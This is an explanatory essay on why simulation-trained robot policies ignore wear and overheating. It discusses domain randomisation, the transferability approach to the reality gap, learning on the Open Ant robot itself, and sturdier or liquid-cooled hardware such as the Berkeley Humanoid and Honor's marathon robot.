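One could try to treat damage the same way. Suppose the designer of the imaginary one-gear robot has no formula for wear but distrusts high torques. The designer therefore makes the simulated robot unpredictable above 12 newton metres, so that it moves forwards in some trials, stalls in others and sometimes rolls backwards. A reliable policy would stay at 12, where the gear lasts about 194,000 steps, or 16 minutes, instead of ten seconds.

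But the designer had to supply the figure of 12. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) object that Jakobi gives no general method for choosing what to make noisy, which they say is especially hard for legged robots. To choose the right noise for damage, a designer has to know which loads are dangerous, and that knowledge is most of what a damage model contains.

### Why randomisation leaves damage free

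Domain randomisation applies the same idea in modern training by simulating thousands of robots with slightly different settings. For the Berkeley Humanoid, Liao and colleagues varied ground friction, the bounciness of contacts and outside pushes over wide ranges. They varied the robot's own properties much less, because they had design files for its parts and had measured the friction in each actuator. They did not vary a general "motor strength", a common shortcut, because it is hard to tell how wide its range should be. Too much variation slows training and makes policies overcautious.

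Let w stand for one set of sampled settings, or one "world". In that world, a load x earns a reward R(x, w) and causes damage that costs D(x, w). The owner of the robot wants to maximise

average over w of [R(x, w) − D(x, w)]

The simulator doesn't compute D in any world, so training maximises

average over w of R(x, w)

Sampling more worlds gives a better estimate of the average reward, but the average still omits damage because the reward in every world does. If a higher load earns more in every world, it also earns more on average, so training still pushes the load up to the cap. Two gaits that earn the same reward in every world also have the same average, even if one wears out the gears twenty times as fast.

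Randomisation can still lower the load by accident. Suppose the gear robot's foot slips above a certain torque, which varies from world to world, and the robot earns no reward when it slips. The policy can't sense which world it is in. The table gives the torque with the highest average reward, assuming all values in each range are equally likely.

| What varies between worlds | Best torque (Nm) | Gear life (steps) |
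|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 1,950 |
| Speed gained per newton metre, from 0.08 to 0.12 m/s | 20 | 1,950 |
| Torque at which the foot slips, from 15 to 20 Nm | 15 | 26,000 |
| Torque at which the foot slips, from 10 to 20 Nm | 10 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, slippery floors happen to protect the gear almost exactly as well as the correct repair cost did. With better grip, as in the third row, the gear lasts about two minutes. The margin depends on the floors, and fitting a weaker gear would not change it.

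Varying the simulated motor's strength can also leave a torque margin. If a jump has to succeed even when the simulated motor has only 80 per cent of its normal strength, it can't need more than 80 per cent of the real motor's torque. If wear rises with the ninth power of torque, a gear lasts more than seven times as long at 80 per cent of a given torque. But this works only if the policy doesn't use the spare torque to jump higher.

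In other tasks, randomisation increases the load. Suppose the gear robot has to reach at least 1 metre per second in every world, and the speed it gains per newton metre varies from 0.08 to 0.12 metres per second. If the gain were fixed at 0.1, the robot would need 10 newton metres. With the variation, a robot that can't measure its speed needs 12.5 newton metres to succeed in every world, and the gear wears out more than seven times as fast.

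In one real example, a Go2 running the baseline policy overheated after 19 minutes while carrying 5 kg. In training, Ségas and colleagues had randomised the payload from 0 to 5 kg and shifted the body's centre of mass by up to 5 cm forwards or backwards. This randomisation had prepared the policy to balance the load but not to keep the motors cool.

### Testing a few gaits on the real robot

Mouret and colleagues observed that a simulator is usually accurate for some behaviours and inaccurate for others. Their robot, built from a hobby kit, had four legs and eight motors. Each motor swung back and forth in a fixed rhythm, and two numbers determined the whole gait. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in 10 seconds.

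The best gaits evolved in the simulator alone covered 1,294 mm on average in simulation but only 411 mm on the real robot. The researchers blame the gap mainly on how the simulator handles slipping feet and on unstable gaits, in which a small error quickly grows.

The gaits had only two parameters, so the researchers could map almost every possible gait with 5,500 tests on the real robot and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four separate peaks, while the real one had a single important peak. However, many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, so evolution could have found a good gait in the simulator if the search had been directed to the right region.

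The transferability approach estimates where the simulator can be trusted. It works as follows:

- A population of 40 gaits evolves in the simulator. Every 20 generations, the researchers take the gait that differs most from the others and run it on the robot.
- They compare the robot's real path with its simulated path. The larger the distance between the two, the worse the simulator is at predicting that gait.
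- For each untested gait, the program estimates this mismatch by averaging the results for the tested gaits, giving more weight to similar ones. It judges similarity by the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading, all taken from the simulator.
- Evolution then favours gaits that travel far in the simulator and have a low estimated mismatch. Since these two goals conflict, it keeps a range of compromises.
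- After 200 generations, the researchers choose the fastest gait whose estimated match is good enough.

The program only has to learn where the simulator is wrong, which is easier than learning how the robot moves. For example, it might need only a few tests to find that very fast leg movements never transfer to the real robot.

With about ten real tests per run, the chosen gaits travelled about as far on the robot as in the simulator. They also went further on the robot than gaits from any other method tried, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 tests. The method gives up some speed for predictability, so the chosen gaits fell short of the best possible ones, which could cover about 1,500 mm.

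Unlike randomisation, these tests can reveal a kind of damage that nobody thought to simulate. If a gait snaps a leg in the first second, the real robot stops while the simulated one walks on. This large mismatch steers evolution away from that gait and similar ones, without the program having to identify what broke.

Slow damage is much harder to detect in a 10-second test. At 20 newton metres, the gear robot would break its gear about a quarter of a second before the end of the test, so its path would still match the simulation almost perfectly, although anyone watching would notice the breakage. At 15 newton metres, the gear would last just over two minutes. Each test would use up about 8 per cent of its life, so it would survive all ten tests and the policy would look fully transferable.

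Longer trials would help, but they would take more time and wear out more parts. Damage also carries over from one test to the next. If a harsh gait nearly wears through a gear, a gentle gait tested later may break it, and the program would then steer evolution away from the gentle gait instead of the harsh one.

A team could record motor temperature or inspect the gears after each test, and teach the program to predict those results instead of the path mismatch. That would amount to learning a damage model from experiments. The measurements would also need to be sensitive, because a gait that eventually overheats a leg motor may barely warm it in 10 seconds.

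### Learning on the robot itself

A robot that learns from its own movements can't learn to exploit a simulator, but this way of learning places demands on the hardware. Lupu and colleagues first trained some policies for the Open Ant, the physical version of the simulated Ant, in simulation. Early policies earned high rewards by jittering the feet very quickly, which pushed the simulated robot forwards but not the real one.

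The team traced the problem to the simulator's contacts and motors. They sent rapid commands to the simulated legs and adjusted the softness and damping of MuJoCo's contacts until the body no longer slid across the floor. They also made the simulated motors respond more slowly. These changes removed an exploit that relied on inaccurate physics, but they didn't penalize the heat or gear wear that jitter can cause.

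Even after these corrections, the simulator was poor at predicting which policy was best. The team ran ten policies, with simulated speeds from 13 to 23 cm per second, on the robot for 10 minutes each. All of them walked in the right direction, but the fastest in the simulator came only sixth on the robot.

The reward for learning on the robot itself was only progress in the desired direction. The direction reversed whenever the Ant left a circle with a radius of 30 cm, so nobody had to carry it back to the start. Lupu and colleagues tried two quite different learning algorithms on the standard robot, with five 80-minute runs each. The robot learned to walk in all ten runs. With the simpler algorithm, it reached 2 to 4 cm per second within about an hour.

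Learning by trial and error strains a robot because its first actions are random. The team shortened the initial purely random movement to about four minutes, partly to reduce the risk of damage. They limited the joints' range so the legs couldn't strike each other, and chose large motors for the robot's size. They estimated that the knee needs 0.66 newton metres when two legs carry the body, and picked a motor that can sustain 0.82. In the cheaper version of the robot, the knee needs 0.54 newton metres but its motor can sustain only 0.28. When the team loaded the joints until they stalled, one of the cheaper motors shut down at 72 °C after about half an hour. The larger motors kept working for the full hour, and heat sinks kept them below their limit of 80 °C.

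During development, the feet still wore through, a hip cover fractured, the leg housings cracked and a plastic gear wore down. Lupu and colleagues fitted rubbery "socks" to the feet and strengthened the weak parts. Walking also ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which changed the friction as the robot learned. Their simulator modelled none of this damage, and the researchers found it by using the robot.

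The policy learns much less about damage than the researchers do, because its reward doesn't include repair costs and a crack lowers that reward only once it slows the robot down. By then, the movements that caused the crack may be thousands of time steps in the past. If an algorithm runs at eight time steps a second and discounts future reward by 1 per cent per step, a loss of speed one minute from now counts for less than 1 per cent of its full value.

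Repairs can also hide damage from the learning algorithm. A leg broke during one learning run, possibly because a screw was missing, and the researchers fixed it within 10 minutes and carried on. The repair worked much like a reset in a simulator, because the robot got a working leg back and lost almost no reward. To make the breakage affect the reward, the team would have had to subtract a penalty or let the robot keep learning with a broken leg.

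Learning on hardware solves false physics better than it solves damage. The loads and slips are real, and a movement that immediately breaks something stops earning reward. But a gait that would wear out a knee over several days can still earn the highest reward in an 80-minute experiment.

### Building robots to take the load

Stronger parts can make a missing limit irrelevant without any change to the simulator or the reward. If the gear robot had a gear twice as strong, the new gear would wear at 20 newton metres as the original did at 10. A policy trained without a wear term would still run at the torque cap of 20, but the gear would last a million steps instead of 1,950, so the robot could travel 10 km at full speed instead of 20 metres.

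This works only if the gear can withstand the motor's maximum torque. With a motor that can produce 40 newton metres, the same training would result in a policy that uses all 40, and the stronger gear would fail within ten seconds. Impacts are also a problem because the motor's torque cap doesn't limit them.

Liao and colleagues built the Berkeley Humanoid with tough metal parts and ran its cables through the hollow centres of most joints, where movement wears them less. During their experiments, the robot fell 38 times, on surfaces including concrete and unpaved ground. The only damage was two failures, which the team attributed to loose screws and glue. After most falls, the robot was walking again within 3 to 5 seconds.

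The robot had no structural failures in 38 falls, which is a good record but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8 per cent per fall. It had no arms, which would have added about 6 kg and more parts that could break. A robot with the same proportions but twice the height would weigh eight times as much and fall twice as far, so it would hit the ground with sixteen times the energy but have only eight times as much material to absorb it. Larger humanoids may therefore need policies trained to fall safely as well as strong parts.

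Better cooling is the equivalent, for heat, of a stronger gear. On 19 April 2026, Lightning, a humanoid made by the Chinese phone company Honor, ran the Beijing half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. According to Scientific American (2026), this beat the human world record, and the robot's motors had a liquid-cooling system adapted from the company's smartphones. The robot averaged about 7 metres per second, while the G1 that Inami and colleagues raced over 1,500 metres was limited to 4 metres per second. PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026) quotes an Honor engineer who expects the cooling technology to be useful in industry.

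Cooling raises the torque a motor can sustain. Because heating grows with the square of torque, halving the motor's thermal resistance allows only about 41 per cent more torque at the same temperature.

Ségas and colleagues, who cite a June 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article on the winning robot, point out that liquid cooling adds mass, power draw and cost. In a legged robot, the extra mass cancels some of the benefit. If pumps, pipes and coolant make a robot 10 per cent heavier, its legs need roughly 10 per cent more torque for the same gait, and the motor windings produce 21 per cent more heat. The cooling system has to remove this extra heat before it brings any improvement, and the pump also drains the battery.

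Better cooling also leaves the policy as wasteful as before. Liquid cooling might have kept the crouching Go2 from overheating, but its battery would still have run down early. Cooling makes more sense for a robot that has to run as fast as possible and already produces little unnecessary heat. Even Liao and colleagues, who relied on strong hardware, list heat protection as something future training should simulate.
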